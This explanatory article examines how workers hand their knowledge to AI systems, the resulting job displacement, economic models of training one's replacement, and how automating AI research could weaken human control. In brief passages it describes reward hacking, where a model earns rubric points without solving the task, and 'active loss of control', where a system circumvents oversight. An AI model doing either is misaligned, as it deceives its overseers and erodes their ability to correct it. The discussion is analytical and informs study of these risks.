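# Automating One's Own Work with AI: Displacement and Control Risks

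## What does it mean to automate one's own work?

Automating one's own work means teaching, documenting or delegating one's tasks so that an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do them. A programmer does this by handing a bug to a coding tool, and a lawyer does it by grading a chatbot's legal answers for an hourly fee. In most occupations, the risk is that workers may lose all or part of their jobs to a system they helped improve. AI development also carries a control risk, because its workers are handing over the building and checking of AI systems themselves.

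A software engineer might start by giving an AI tool small repairs, such as fixing a broken export button. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses that repair as its example of a beginner's task. At this stage the engineer reads every changed line and could have written it. Some months later, the engineer describes a whole feature, the tool writes and tests it across many files, and the engineer reads the parts that look risky. Eventually, the tool plans the work, carries it out, and comes back only when it fails or needs permission, so the engineer's job is mostly to approve the work.

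*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks such arrangements on five levels by the role left to the user. The engineer soon reaches the second level, "collaborator", where user and tool divide the tasks and the user can take over at any point, and ends at the fourth, "approver". The fifth level is "observer", where the user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch but cannot otherwise intervene. An approver who accepts forty changes in an afternoon may have understood very few of them, and the paper leaves open how to prevent disengagement and meaningless approvals.

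### Tasks, jobs and replacement

The engineer in this story has not yet lost a job. A task is a piece of work with a usable result, such as a repaired button or a translated letter. A job is a bundle of tasks that one person is responsible for, along with the pay and standing that come with it. AI can take over many of the tasks in a job without ending the job, since the remaining tasks may grow to fill the week. It can also end a job while doing some of the tasks badly, if the employer decides the result is good enough.

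Displacement is the loss of a current job, working hours, or a future job because a machine now does the tasks. The loss of a future job is easy to overlook because nobody is dismissed, as when a company never advertises a junior position it would otherwise have filled next year.

It is hard to observe whether a tool helps with a task or replaces the person doing it. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) gives "translate this into French" as an example of automating a task and "let's write this report together" as an example of helping a person with one. By that distinction, 52% of the work on Claude's website in the January 2026 study was help, down from 57% a year earlier. Anthropic's own report on the data found that automation still dominated in traffic through its programming interface, which lets businesses connect the model to their own software.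 But these figures count conversations, which don't show whose work is replaced. The French request may come from a translator saving an hour or from a client who has stopped hiring one.

Fully replacing a worker requires much more of an AI than helping one. *Our latest work*, the research group Epoch AI's running list of its reports, includes a November 2026 test of six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on Epoch's index of AI capability.

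### Who hands over work, and which parts

Staff at AI companies automate their own work most directly, because they use each model to help build the next. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

Employees elsewhere more often automate their own work because an employer asks. Sarah O'Connor's July 2026 Straits Times column, *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?*, describes how Ford rehired veteran engineers to improve its automated quality systems, and how the investment firm Bridgewater Associates used its own experts to adapt a model to their judgement of financial news. Meta is partly an AI company and partly an ordinary employer. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* covers the news in April 2026 that the company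 was installing software on its US employees' computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional images of the screen. Meta wants to use the recordings to train AI systems to operate a computer as people do. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described in an internal memo a future in which such systems "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review.

Finally, some contractors train models for a living. Mercor, a San Francisco start-up, pays about 30,000 people by the hour to do this, including lawyers, doctors, cooks and osteopaths, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). AI created this training work, but the jobs the work puts at risk may belong to other members of the contractors' professions.

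Which tasks a person can hand over to AI depends heavily on how quickly someone can check the results. Software engineers have gone furthest in automating their own work. O'Connor points out that code is testable and follows rules, and that programmers had already posted vast numbers of examples on forums for models to learn from. Anthropic reports that its engineers still set the goal but no longer need to specify the method.

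Researchers' work is more mixed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Running a well-specified experiment is now easy to delegate, and Anthropic states that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at it. The company still sees large gaps in Claude's ability to choose goals, and says people's remaining advantages include judging which results to trust and when an approach has reached a dead end.

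Much of a manager's work is of this second kind. Anthropic's most senior staff decide which problems deserve attention, such as what a team should build next quarter, and no automated test can quickly tell whether they chose correctly. A manager can therefore delegate the briefing before a decision more easily than the decision itself. This may change, since Anthropic suspects that models will eventually acquire "research taste", as they have other abilities they once lacked, though it also allows that present training methods may never produce it.

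### How a model learns and how an agent works

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function made of simple connected units. The strengths of the connections are its weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the model's output closer to a target. Developers do not write the model's rules by hand, so they cannot simply look up the rule behind a bad answer and correct it.

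Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe two main stages of training. In pre-training, the model processes a very large amount of text and other data, much of it from the internet, and learns largely by predicting what comes next. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge but little polish.

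Post-training then adapts the base model for use, and an individual worker's knowledge matters most at this stage. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen examples, which may be an expert's worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, they reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. The reward can come from human preferences, including those of lawyers and doctors who grade models' answers under contract (Hornstein and Weinberg, *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*). It can also come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A supervisor can read these steps for signs of trouble.

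An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions, such as running code, to reach a goal. It consists of a model and software that gives the model tools such as a memory, a web browser or access to a computer. The model receives the goal and the current state of the work and produces an instruction. The software executes the instruction and returns the result, which the model uses to produce the next one. For the broken export button, an agent might read the complaint, search the code, edit a file, run the tests, see one fail, and edit again. Agents can also pass parts of the work to other agents, so one person's request may set off hours of activity that nobody watches as it happens.

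### Two risks and where they meet

A displaced worker loses income first. Bengio and colleagues note that earlier waves of automation caused significant hardship for the people they displaced, although many workers saw strong gains in real wages in the longer term. Workers can also lose standing while keeping their salary. Anthropic quotes one employee who wrote, about the days when everything works, "I can't help but think nothing I do matters".

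Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or redirect an AI system. Official and academic definitions differ in strictness. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reserves the term for systems outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies the term more broadly, to any system that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer, so a merely erratic system could qualify.

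People can also lose control of a system that doesn't resist them. The same paper discusses a distinction between active loss of control, in which a system circumvents or opposes human oversight, and passive loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions out of trust or under pressure from competitors. The engineer who ends up approving everything has taken a small step toward passive loss of control.

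In most trades, displacement and loss of control are separate risks. A translator who loses work to a language model was never in a position to correct that model, but a displaced worker in AI development was one of the people who understood the system and could correct it. Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it, and automation can weaken both. A company that needs fewer researchers has fewer people to review the work, and those who stay may lose the detailed knowledge that comes from doing it by hand.

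Automation could also improve oversight. Researchers who no longer do routine coding might spend more time on review. Agents leave fuller records than people do, and a company can monitor them continuously, which staff would not tolerate. Chan and colleagues present all of this as possible rather than established, and they add that researchers could instead spend the saved time making models more capable. Control can also weaken without any layoffs if a company's engineers approve work they have not read.

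An uncaught mistake matters more in this field because one AI model may help build the next. A model built wholly or partly by an earlier model is called a successor system. Partly built successors already exist, since Claude writes much of the code Anthropic uses to develop new versions of Claude. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark has described wholly built successors, where each version of Claude could build the next with no human involvement.

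In recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and build more capable successors, which then do the same. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists better code and designs as the narrowest form, and adds improvement through data and through many agents that divide the labour. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which traces the idea to a 1965 discussion by I. J. Good, points out that a laboratory of people, agents, automated tests and computers could form the loop just as well as a single program that rewrites its own code, which is what the word "self" leads some readers to imagine. In either case, the gains from one round must add to the capacity for the next. A rising share of AI in research does not by itself show that this is happening.

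Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable. It worries about misalignment, in which a system pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend. Rare flaws in present models could become more frequent and less understood as those models build their successors, until people lose control. The company also describes a better outcome, in which well-aligned models find safety methods that people have missed, but both scenarios are conjectures about systems that do not yet exist.

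### Frederick Taylor's stopwatches

Employers were collecting their workers' knowledge long before AI. O'Connor recalls that Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer and early management consultant, sent managers on to factory floors with stopwatches and notebooks to record every stage of every job. In *Principles of Scientific Management*, Taylor (1911) called "rule-of-thumb or traditional knowledge" the craftsman's principal asset. Managers were to gather that knowledge, reduce it to rules, and give each worker written instructions at least a day before the work.

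By Taylor's own account, labourers at the Bethlehem Steel Company were each loading about 12½ tons of pig iron a day, and he concluded that a first-class man could load 47. He offered a worker whom he called Schmidt $1.85 a day instead of $1.15 to do exactly as an overseer told him. The load was to rise almost fourfold and the wage by about 60%. In *The Principles of Scientific Management*, Taylor observed that a man who found a quicker method would almost inevitably keep it secret to outproduce the others and earn more. O'Connor writes that workers hated the loss of discretion and that strikes broke out where employers adopted the system.

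Taylor still needed Schmidt to carry the iron, whereas a model trained on an expert's judgement can apply it without the expert. Taylor also took the planning away from workers, who still carried out the work. An engineer who approves a model's work keeps some of the planning but hands the execution to the model. This puts the engineer in the position of Taylor's foremen, who, Taylor conceded, knew far less than the workers under them combined.

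A stopwatch can also capture only some of what workers know. Much of experts' knowledge is tacit, meaning that they use it but have never written it down, and O'Connor argues that an employer can get it into a bespoke AI system only with their consent and active help. That gives workers some leverage, and it creates an incentive problem that economists have begun to model, as Nordqvist (2026) describes in *Why training an AI replacement can create a dilemma for workers*. Meta's recording programme is closer to Taylor's method. According to TechTarget, the company promises not to use the data to evaluate performance, but its US employees cannot opt out of the tracking on their work computers.

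## How does a worker's knowledge get into an AI system?

Companies pass workers' knowledge to AI systems through five main channels: written instructions, recordings of computer use, corrections and ratings, finished work, and practice tasks with a marking scheme. The channels differ in how much tacit knowledge they capture and in whether they change the model's weights or only the text it receives during a task.

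For example, suppose a customer tells a support engineer that a nightly data transfer keeps failing with the error "login rejected". The obvious explanation is a wrong password, but the engineer checks the clock on the customer's server and finds it six minutes slow. The login system rejects any request whose time stamp is more than five minutes off. The engineer turns on automatic clock correction, and the transfers work again.

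A password reset would also have seemed to work, because customers restart the server after a reset and the restart corrects the clock for about a week. The engineer learned this from a series of reopened complaints and never wrote it down. This tacit knowledge consists of an exception (some login errors have nothing to do with passwords) and a reason why the plausible answer is wrong (the reset only hides the fault).

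### Written procedures and instruction files

In the simplest case, the engineer writes down how to handle failed transfers, and the company stores the text where an AI agent can read it. In late 2025, Anthropic introduced a format for this called Agent Skills. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with small programs, that an agent loads when a task requires it. The World of Chinese, a magazine, reported in May 2026 that the format had become a cross-platform standard, adopted by Microsoft, OpenAI and more than 20 other AI labs.

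An instruction file does not change the model's weights. The model reads the file along with the customer's complaint, and the file affects only tasks where the agent loads it. A company can therefore introduce a new procedure within minutes, inspect every line of it, and withdraw it by deleting the file. It can also use the file with another supplier's model.

This channel can miss exceptions because people write down what comes to mind. Asked about login errors, the engineer may well write "reset the password and restart the server", because that is the official procedure and nobody mentioned clocks. The exception about clocks gets into the file only if someone asks about past failures, or if the agent makes the mistake and the engineer adds a line about it.

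Colleague Skill, a Chinese open-source project, brought the format into public debate. It gained more than 6,600 stars, which work like bookmarks, in five days on the code-sharing site GitHub. Jiang's South China Morning Post article, *Colleague Skill*, describes the project as an attempt to harvest people's abilities as reusable AI skills. The skills on offer included the supposed abilities of Steve Jobs and the Buddha as well as those of office workers. Internet users in China began to speak of "refining a colleague", as one might refine ore.

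The stars measure attention but don't show how many offices used the tool or how well it worked. Jiang treats the project largely as a meme among young workers who already feared for their jobs, and The World of Chinese notes that some people consider the threat overblown. The fear was still reasonable in one respect, because a file of this kind is easy to make, and a co-worker or manager with access to someone's messages could make one without that person's help.

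### Recordings of screens and actions

Customer support companies already hold large archives of what their staff tell customers. Most AI for call centres learns from call recordings, chat transcripts and notes in customer records, according to CX Today's *Meta Is Building AI Agents From Keystrokes*. These records leave out how employees move between screens and applications, and the workarounds that experienced staff develop over years. A transcript of the clock case would show the engineer asking the customer to hold and then to try again, but it would omit the whole diagnosis, which took place on the screen in between.

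Meta tried to record this missing part through its Model Capability Initiative, which captured employees' keystrokes and mouse movements. The programme ran on a list of work-related applications and websites, according to Allwork.Space's *Meta To Track Employee Keystrokes, Mouse Movements To Train AI Models* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. The immediate goal was to improve Meta's models at basic tasks they still struggled with, such as using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. A research scientist at the company wrote that all employees could help "simply by doing their daily work".

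A developer typically cuts such recordings into pairs, each with an image of the screen and the action the person took next. Training then adjusts the model's weights so that it predicts the action from the image. With enough pairs, the model learns to operate ordinary software.

But the recording would show the engineer reading a login error and opening the clock settings without explaining why. A model might learn to open the clock settings after every login error, or it might learn nothing from such a rare step. It could learn the real rule only from many similar cases, including some where the clock was right and the password was wrong.

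Recordings also capture much that is unrelated to the job. Meta's staff worried about passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. When employees raised the inclusion of Gmail on the list of approved applications, Bosworth, the chief technology officer, suggested that they avoid checking personal email on work computers, Platformer reported. Meta excluded its European staff because privacy and labour laws there prevent this kind of tracking. Some employees also feared that the data would help build systems to replace them.

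More than 1,800 employees signed a petition to scrap the programme, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). In early June, Meta let staff pause the tracking for up to half an hour at a time. They could also request a permanent exclusion, though Hale thought Meta was unlikely to grant every request (*'We have heard your concerns'*, 2026).

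Meta paused the programme later that month for a different reason. An engineer there had found that people across the company could open the collected data, which included private conversations. Washenko (2026), in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*, reported the halt on 22 June. In mid-September, Business Standard described the programme as suspended rather than cancelled, and Meta had indicated that participation would be optional if it returned. Meta has not disclosed whether it trained any model on the recordings, so the episode is evidence of what a large employer was willing to collect, but not much evidence of how well the method works.

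### Corrections and ratings

Most recorded work is routine, and a capable model can already do much of it. A correction is more valuable because it shows where the person had knowledge the model lacked. Bosworth's memo on his plans for Meta also described "a closed loop" in which agents could identify where employees had felt the need to step in, and could then do better the next time.

In the support case, an agent might draft a reply telling the customer to reset the password. The engineer deletes the draft and writes instructions for correcting the clock. The company now has a rejected and an accepted answer to the same complaint, with no extra work from the engineer.

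Developers also pay people to make such comparisons all day. A rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The developer uses many of these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives each answer a score. If answer A scores r(A) and answer B scores r(B), a common formula for the chance that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). The chance is 50% if the scores are equal and about 88% if A leads by two points. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the raters' choices.

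The reward model can then score millions of answers that no person reads, and reinforcement learning adjusts the main model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Human rating therefore tends to produce an automated rater. How much human rating a developer still needs depends on how far it trusts the automated scores on new kinds of question.

GlobalLogic, a contractor, employed people to rate the output of Google's AI products. According to WIRED's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* (2025), internal documents suggested that GlobalLogic was using these raters to train a Google system that would rate answers automatically, with the aim of replacing them. More than 200 contractors lost their jobs. Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors* adds that some heard the reason was a "ramp-down" of the project, while others blamed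 their own complaints about pay and conditions. The documents support the raters' suspicion that they were training their replacement, but do not establish that the automated rater was the reason for the dismissals.

At Covalen, a Meta contractor, roughly 500 annotators check AI-generated material against Meta's rules on dangerous and illegal content. One of them, quoted in *‘It’s Undignified’*, described each decision as the "perfect decision for the AI to emulate".

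OpenAI uses contractors on a far larger scale. Drawing on internal documents, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that some OpenAI projects involve more than ten thousand contractors. In one project, hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and criticise the responses, checking, for example, whether the chatbot flattered the user.

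These contractors are not allowed to use AI, and reviewers cannot use Grammarly or machine translation either. OpenAI is paying for human judgement, and models that train on AI-generated text can get steadily worse, which is known as model collapse. Some contractors use AI anyway. Two of Cox's sources knew of people who had lost their work over it, and one contractor shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, confirmed that it immediately removes anyone it catches using AI.

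Catching them takes judgement as well. Reviewers are not allowed to use AI detection software, which their instructions describe as unreliable. They look instead for repetitive wording, certain punctuation habits and suspiciously fast work, and they must not tell the person under review what made them suspicious. Another contractor, who had trained models for several companies, admitted to resisting by choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst, but doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating too. Cox's evidence comes from four contractors and a few documents, which is too little to estimate what share of the ratings is bad.

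Even an honest rating usually records a preference without the reason, and it is only as good as the rater's knowledge at the time. A rater who has never dealt with a slow clock would probably prefer the password answer, which is shorter and sounds right. The customer might be an even worse judge. After the reset and restart, the transfer runs, the customer clicks "problem solved", and the system receives a reward for the wrong diagnosis. The complaint that arrives a week later corrects the error only if someone connects it to the first complaint.

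### Finished work as an example

A company can also hand over the results of the work, such as closed support cases, contracts, financial models or computer code. A developer may fine-tune a model on them, which changes its weights. The company can instead keep them in an archive that an agent searches while it works. The archive then has much the same effect as a very long, disorganized instruction file.

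The engineer's note on the closed case might read "server clock slow, corrected, transfer restored". A model can learn from this note that a slow clock can cause a login error, which the official procedure left out. But the same archive also includes cases where a colleague reset the password and the customer was satisfied for only a week. If there are ten such cases for every correct diagnosis, a model that copies the archive will usually recommend a reset.

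In China, some employers have built replicas of individual staff from such archives. *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* (Hou, 2026) describes a gaming media company in Shandong province where an employee resigned and an AI model trained on his working habits and conversations remained in his place. It greeted his former colleagues as his "digital avatar". The Jerusalem Post describes a workplace replica that sends interview invitations and makes slides and spreadsheets. An employee called it "a bit clumsy" and said it could follow only simple instructions. This is roughly what one would expect, because an archive of messages and files contains many routine requests but little of the thinking behind difficult decisions.

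AI developers try to fill this gap by paying experts to produce examples from scratch. Mercor has its contractors break their jobs into step-by-step tasks, according to Business Report's *How today’s AI trainers could be tomorrow’s displaced workers*. The experts write model answers, called "golden outputs", and some also write a "reasoning trace", which sets out every step towards the answer in the style of a chatbot thinking aloud. Other projects ask teams of bankers or lawyers to play the staff of an invented company and create a hundred or more of its emails, slides and forecasts.

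A reasoning trace could contain the engineer's whole diagnosis, including why the reset is a trap, but it would still be a reconstruction. Experts who explain a quick judgement afterwards may describe an orderly sequence of steps they never consciously took, and may leave out the cue that mattered.

### Practice tasks with a marking scheme

Outside software, most professional work has no automatic test like those that check a program, so AI companies pay professionals to write one.

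A practice task has a situation, a set of tools and a marking scheme, usually called a rubric. For the support case, the engineer would set up a simulated server with a slow clock and a customer reporting "login rejected". The rubric might give three points for checking the clock before changing anything, three for making a lasting repair, and none for resetting the password. The model attempts the task many times, and a person or another model marks each attempt against the rubric. The marks serve as the reward in reinforcement learning.

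This channel can draw out the most tacit knowledge, because developers often want only tasks that their current model fails, which contractors call "stumpers". To write one, the engineer has to find a case where the obvious answer is wrong and explain why it deserves no points, in terms that someone else can use for grading. The experience of the reopened complaints becomes an explicit test of whether the transfers still work after the simulation has run forward by a week.

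The training doesn't cover anything the expert leaves out of the rubric. A model may also learn reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task's measure without achieving the task's purpose. For example, if the rubric rewards any mention of the clock, the model can earn the points by mentioning the clock in every reply. A simulated server contains only the faults that somebody thought to build into it, but real customers keep finding new ones.

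Hiring professionals doesn't guarantee that their expertise goes into the model. A freelance journalist quoted in the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* labels AI-generated videos for clarity and visual errors. "I feel like I'm not using journalism skills at all," he said.

It is uncertain how long such work can last. In an article excerpted on Longreads, the journalist Josh Dzieza predicts that any particular job of this kind will end once machines can mimic the skill, and that experts will eventually run out of skills to sell. His prediction seems right for a fixed skill, such as spotting a slow clock. It is less clear for a trade whose problems keep changing, since someone has to encounter each new fault first. But the engineer learned about clocks by handling complaints, and if an agent now handles them, fewer people will have the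 chance to discover the next exception.

### Who owns the material, and who agreed?

The company usually owns what these channels produce. Employers generally hold the rights to documents, code and case notes that employees create as part of their jobs, and training contractors typically sign over the rights to whatever they submit. The engineer can still use their knowledge of slow clocks in another job, but normally has no claim on the instruction file or on the income from a model trained on it.

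Tacit knowledge fits this arrangement badly because it was never a document that anyone could own. Chen Tianhao, a public policy professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in The World of Chinese that such knowledge should in principle belong to the workers who developed it, and that employment contracts should define who may use it and within what limits. Lawyers cited by The Jerusalem Post say that the chat histories, work emails and personal work habits used to build replicas of workers count as personal information under Chinese law. An employer could therefore own an email as a business record and still face limits on using it to imitate the person who wrote it.

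Workers also differ in how much they know about the process and how far they have consented to it. Mercor's contractors know they are training AI and accept payment for it, but they often don't know whose model they are training, because projects run under code names and managers refer only to "the client". Meta told its American staff about the recordings but at first gave them no way to refuse. GlobalLogic's raters knew they were improving Google's products, which is much weaker consent than agreeing to train an automated rater. ChatGPT's users are even further from informed consent. An engineer who discusses a difficult fault with the chatbot may not expect a contractor to read the conversation and grade the reply.

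Consent is also harder to withdraw for some channels than for others. A company can delete an instruction file or remove a former employee's messages from an archive that an agent searches. But once training has spread the engineer's knowledge across a model's weights, there is no single entry to delete, and the dependable remedy is to retrain the model without that data.

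## Why would anyone train their own replacement?

Workers can rarely take back their knowledge once a model has been trained on it, so any bargaining over it should happen beforehand. Many workers share it anyway. Some expect the system to help them rather than replace them, some earn good money by teaching it, and some fear losing their jobs sooner if they refuse. Economists have begun to work out when workers benefit from cooperating and how much employers must pay them to do so.

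### Shirking, cooperating and obstructing

*Training Your Replacement* (Gans and Landry, 2026) starts from a standard model of wages that Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz published in 1984. In the model, an employer cannot watch its staff all the time, so it pays them more than they could get elsewhere. A worker who shirks then risks losing what economists call worker rent, which is what a job is worth to a worker beyond the best available alternative.

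Gans and Landry add an AI system that learns a job from the person doing it and takes over once it has learned enough. The worker can still shirk, which saves effort but produces nothing and gives the system nothing to learn from. A worker who does the job can cooperate by working in a way that teaches the system, or obstruct by working properly while keeping the system from learning. For example, a support engineer who traces a login error to a slow server clock could correct the clock but write only "transfer restored" in the case notes. This would solve the customer's problem without teaching the system what caused it.

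Employers normally deter shirking with the threat of dismissal. The threat is weaker when workers are training their replacements, because those who cooperate will also lose their jobs, only later. Nordqvist gives a different reason, that dismissal would leave the employer without a trainer, but in the paper the employer replaces a dismissed worker at once.

The size of the effect depends on how quickly the employer catches shirkers and how quickly workers complete the training. Let V be the worker rent, c the value the worker places on avoiding a year's effort, and d the yearly rate at which the employer catches shirkers. Without AI, working is worthwhile if d × V is at least c, because shirking saves the effort but puts V at risk. Let m be the yearly rate at which a cooperating worker completes the training. Shirking now also postpones the end of the job, so working is worthwhile only if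 (d − m) × V is at least c, and the minimum rent rises from c/d to c/(d − m). If the employer takes two years on average to catch a shirker (d = 0.5) and training takes five years on average (m = 0.2), the minimum rent rises by two-thirds.

A worker whom the employer still wants to hire is therefore better off with the AI than without it, as long as the employer pays only wages. A system that learns slowly can even create a job that would not otherwise exist, and that job may pay more than the worker produces because the employer also gets a trained system. A system that learns quickly can destroy a job without automating it, because the wage needed to hire someone becomes so high that the employer hires no one and the system never learns the work.

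Higher wages do not prevent obstruction, because an obstructing worker collects them too. A worker has a reason to obstruct if cooperating would end the job sooner than the employer would notice the obstruction. If the employer would take four years on average to notice that the engineer leaves out exceptions, the engineer has a reason to obstruct any training that would finish sooner. An employer that relies on wages alone may therefore train more slowly than the technology allows, so that nobody obstructs. It may slow down further because faster training also raises the rent, and beyond some point the extra rent exceeds the value of the extra speed.

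### A payment on completion

A bonus for completing the training gives the worker a reason to finish it. Gans and Landry find that if the bonus equals the rent the worker would earn without AI, and the worker can count on receiving it, the slowdown disappears and so does the worker's gain from AI.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the support engineer's job is worth $30,000 a year more than the best alternative. The discount rate is 10%, so money a year from now counts for about a tenth less than money today. A permanent job is then worth $30,000 / 0.10 = $300,000 more than the alternative. Gans and Landry use "rent" for this total, not the yearly amount, so the matching bonus is $300,000 rather than $30,000.

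If training takes T years, the engineer receives $30,000 a year during training and the bonus at the end. In today's money, the yearly payments are worth $300,000 × (1 − e^(−0.1T)) and the bonus is worth $300,000 × e^(−0.1T). These add up to $300,000 for any T, so the engineer is indifferent to how long the training takes.

| Training takes | Yearly sums, in today's money | Bonus, in today's money | Total |
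|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $29,000 | $271,000 | $300,000 |
| 2 years | $54,000 | $246,000 | $300,000 |
| 5 years | $118,000 | $182,000 | $300,000 |
| 10 years | $190,000 | $110,000 | $300,000 |

Without a bonus, the engineer would gain about $64,000 by stretching the training from two years to five. A $100,000 bonus would cut that gain to about $42,000, so the engineer would still have a good reason to be slow.

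The engineer also has to believe the employer will pay. Once the system works, the employer can save $300,000 by denying that this engineer's cooperation completed it. Gans and Landry expect such payments only where someone can verify completion and the employer can commit to a large enough sum. The two sides could agree on a test, such as the system resolving 95% of login complaints without help for three months. But the test would give the engineer a reason to teach the system only what it needs to pass and leave out the rare cases.

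In the model, the job ends completely when training succeeds. Nordqvist points out that many AI projects change only part of a job, and that the paper neither measures how often employees resist nor compares bonus schemes at real companies. An employer might also offer retraining or another post, which the paper does not examine.

### When a colleague knows the same thing

The engineer can hold out for $300,000 only if nobody else can teach the system about slow clocks. Suppose a colleague on the night shift knows the same thing and has an equally valuable job. Either of them could teach the system well enough to replace them both, and the company offers $50,000 to anyone who does.

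Refusing preserves the engineer's job, worth $300,000, only if the colleague also refuses. The expected value of refusing is therefore $300,000 multiplied by the chance that the colleague refuses. Accepting pays $50,000 either way, so it becomes the better choice once the engineer thinks the colleague is more than five-sixths likely to accept.

Larger teams are in an even weaker position. If the engineer has ten such colleagues, and each independently has a 20% chance of accepting, the chance that at least one accepts is about 89%. The engineer should then take the money, even though each colleague will probably refuse it. The company is in a stronger position because it loses the system only if all eleven refuse, whereas a sole expert could have blocked it alone.

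Zoë Cullen, Danielle Li and Shengwu Li model this effect more generally. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* explains that one worker's recorded knowledge can substitute for another's, so each sale strengthens the employer's bargaining position against the other workers. The workers they surveyed preferred individual ownership, the right to control and sell their own data. Cullen, Li and Li conclude in *Labor as Capital* that this preference can backfire because sellers ignore the harm to their colleagues, and that collective ownership avoids the problem. In the example, the engineer and the night-shift colleague could together ask for $600,000, and the company could no longer play one against the other.

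The two models also predict different effects on wages. Gans and Landry assume that the employer sets pay at hiring, before the system has learned anything, and find that pay rises. It falls in the model by Cullen, Li and Li, who assume that the two sides bargain later, when the employer can fall back on the system. Gans and Landry note that both could happen in one company, with high wages while the system learns and lower wages afterwards for whoever remains.

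Wu and Sundararajan (2025), in *Incentives for Digital Twins*, consider a worker who trains a personal "AI twin" before the employer offers a contract. The twin starts out less capable than the worker. Training it makes the work easier and the results better, but a very good twin would weaken the worker's position in wage negotiations, so the worker limits the training and gives up some of that quality and convenience. The support engineer might teach the twin to draft routine replies but keep the clock diagnosis to themselves.

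All three models predict that workers will teach less than they could when teaching weakens their position. This prediction depends on workers being able to hold something back, which is plausible. Gans and Landry cite a survey by Cullen, Li and Li in which 91% of full-time US workers named at least one thing they could do to limit the data their employer records. The most common choices were communicating off the record and writing less detailed documentation, neither of which necessarily reduces their output.

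### How many workers hold back?

The most widely repeated figure is that more than a third of workers say they hoard their expertise. *Employees Conceal Their Expertise To Ward Off AI Replacement* (Michelle, September 2026) linked this to fears that companies could use workers' knowledge to train AI. Fast Company's *More than a third of workers say they’re hoarding expertise* goes further and attributes it to fear of the agents that workers are training.

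The number probably comes from a 2025 survey by the technology consultancy Adaptavist. The survey predates Meta's recording programme. According to Workplace Journal's *AI job fears driving knowledge hoarding in workplaces, report finds* (2025), 35% of 4,000 knowledge workers in the UK, the US, Germany and Canada were gatekeeping knowledge to protect their job security, and 38% were reluctant to train others in areas they considered personal strengths. ACS, an Australian professional body for technology workers, attributes the hoarding to fear of AI.

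These answers are weak evidence that workers refuse to train AI. They are mainly about sharing knowledge with colleagues, and employees withheld useful knowledge from each other long before language models existed. The survey also relies on people admitting that they withhold knowledge, and Adaptavist has a commercial interest in the problem.

Two experiments address the question more directly. Lee (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, had knowledge workers create materials from their own expertise and decide whether to let people or AI systems reuse them. The type of recipient, human or AI, mainly affected whether participants shared at all, rather than which parts they shared. Participants tended to think about helping others when the recipient was a person, but when it was an AI system they worried about being replaced, losing control over the material, and what would happen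 to it later.

Cullen, Li and Li showed half of 971 online participants a video explaining that companies can train AI on records of workers' behaviour, including the participants' own survey answers. The others saw a similar video that did not mention AI training. When the researchers offered $10 for participants' past survey data, 41% of the first group refused, compared with 25% of the second. Because participants were assigned to the groups at random, the information probably caused the difference. But refusing $10 for old survey answers is much easier than defying an employer, and most of the informed group still sold their data.

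Trattner (2026) argues in *The question behind AI panic* that workers may also hide how much AI has helped them when working faster makes them look replaceable. Fast Company compares workers' caution with what Frederick Taylor called "systematic soldiering", in which factory workers deliberately kept a slow pace because they expected that if they sped up, management would demand more work without a matching rise in pay.

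Some employees undermine AI projects, though not always to save their jobs. The software company Writer, which sells AI to businesses, and the research firm Workplace Intelligence surveyed 2,400 knowledge workers in Europe and North America, according to Workplace Insight's *Workers sabotage AI rollout as mistrust in the tech grows, survey finds*. Fortune (2026) reported in April that 30% of those who admitted to sabotage said they feared AI would take their job. Another 28% cited security risks.

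### Reasons to cooperate

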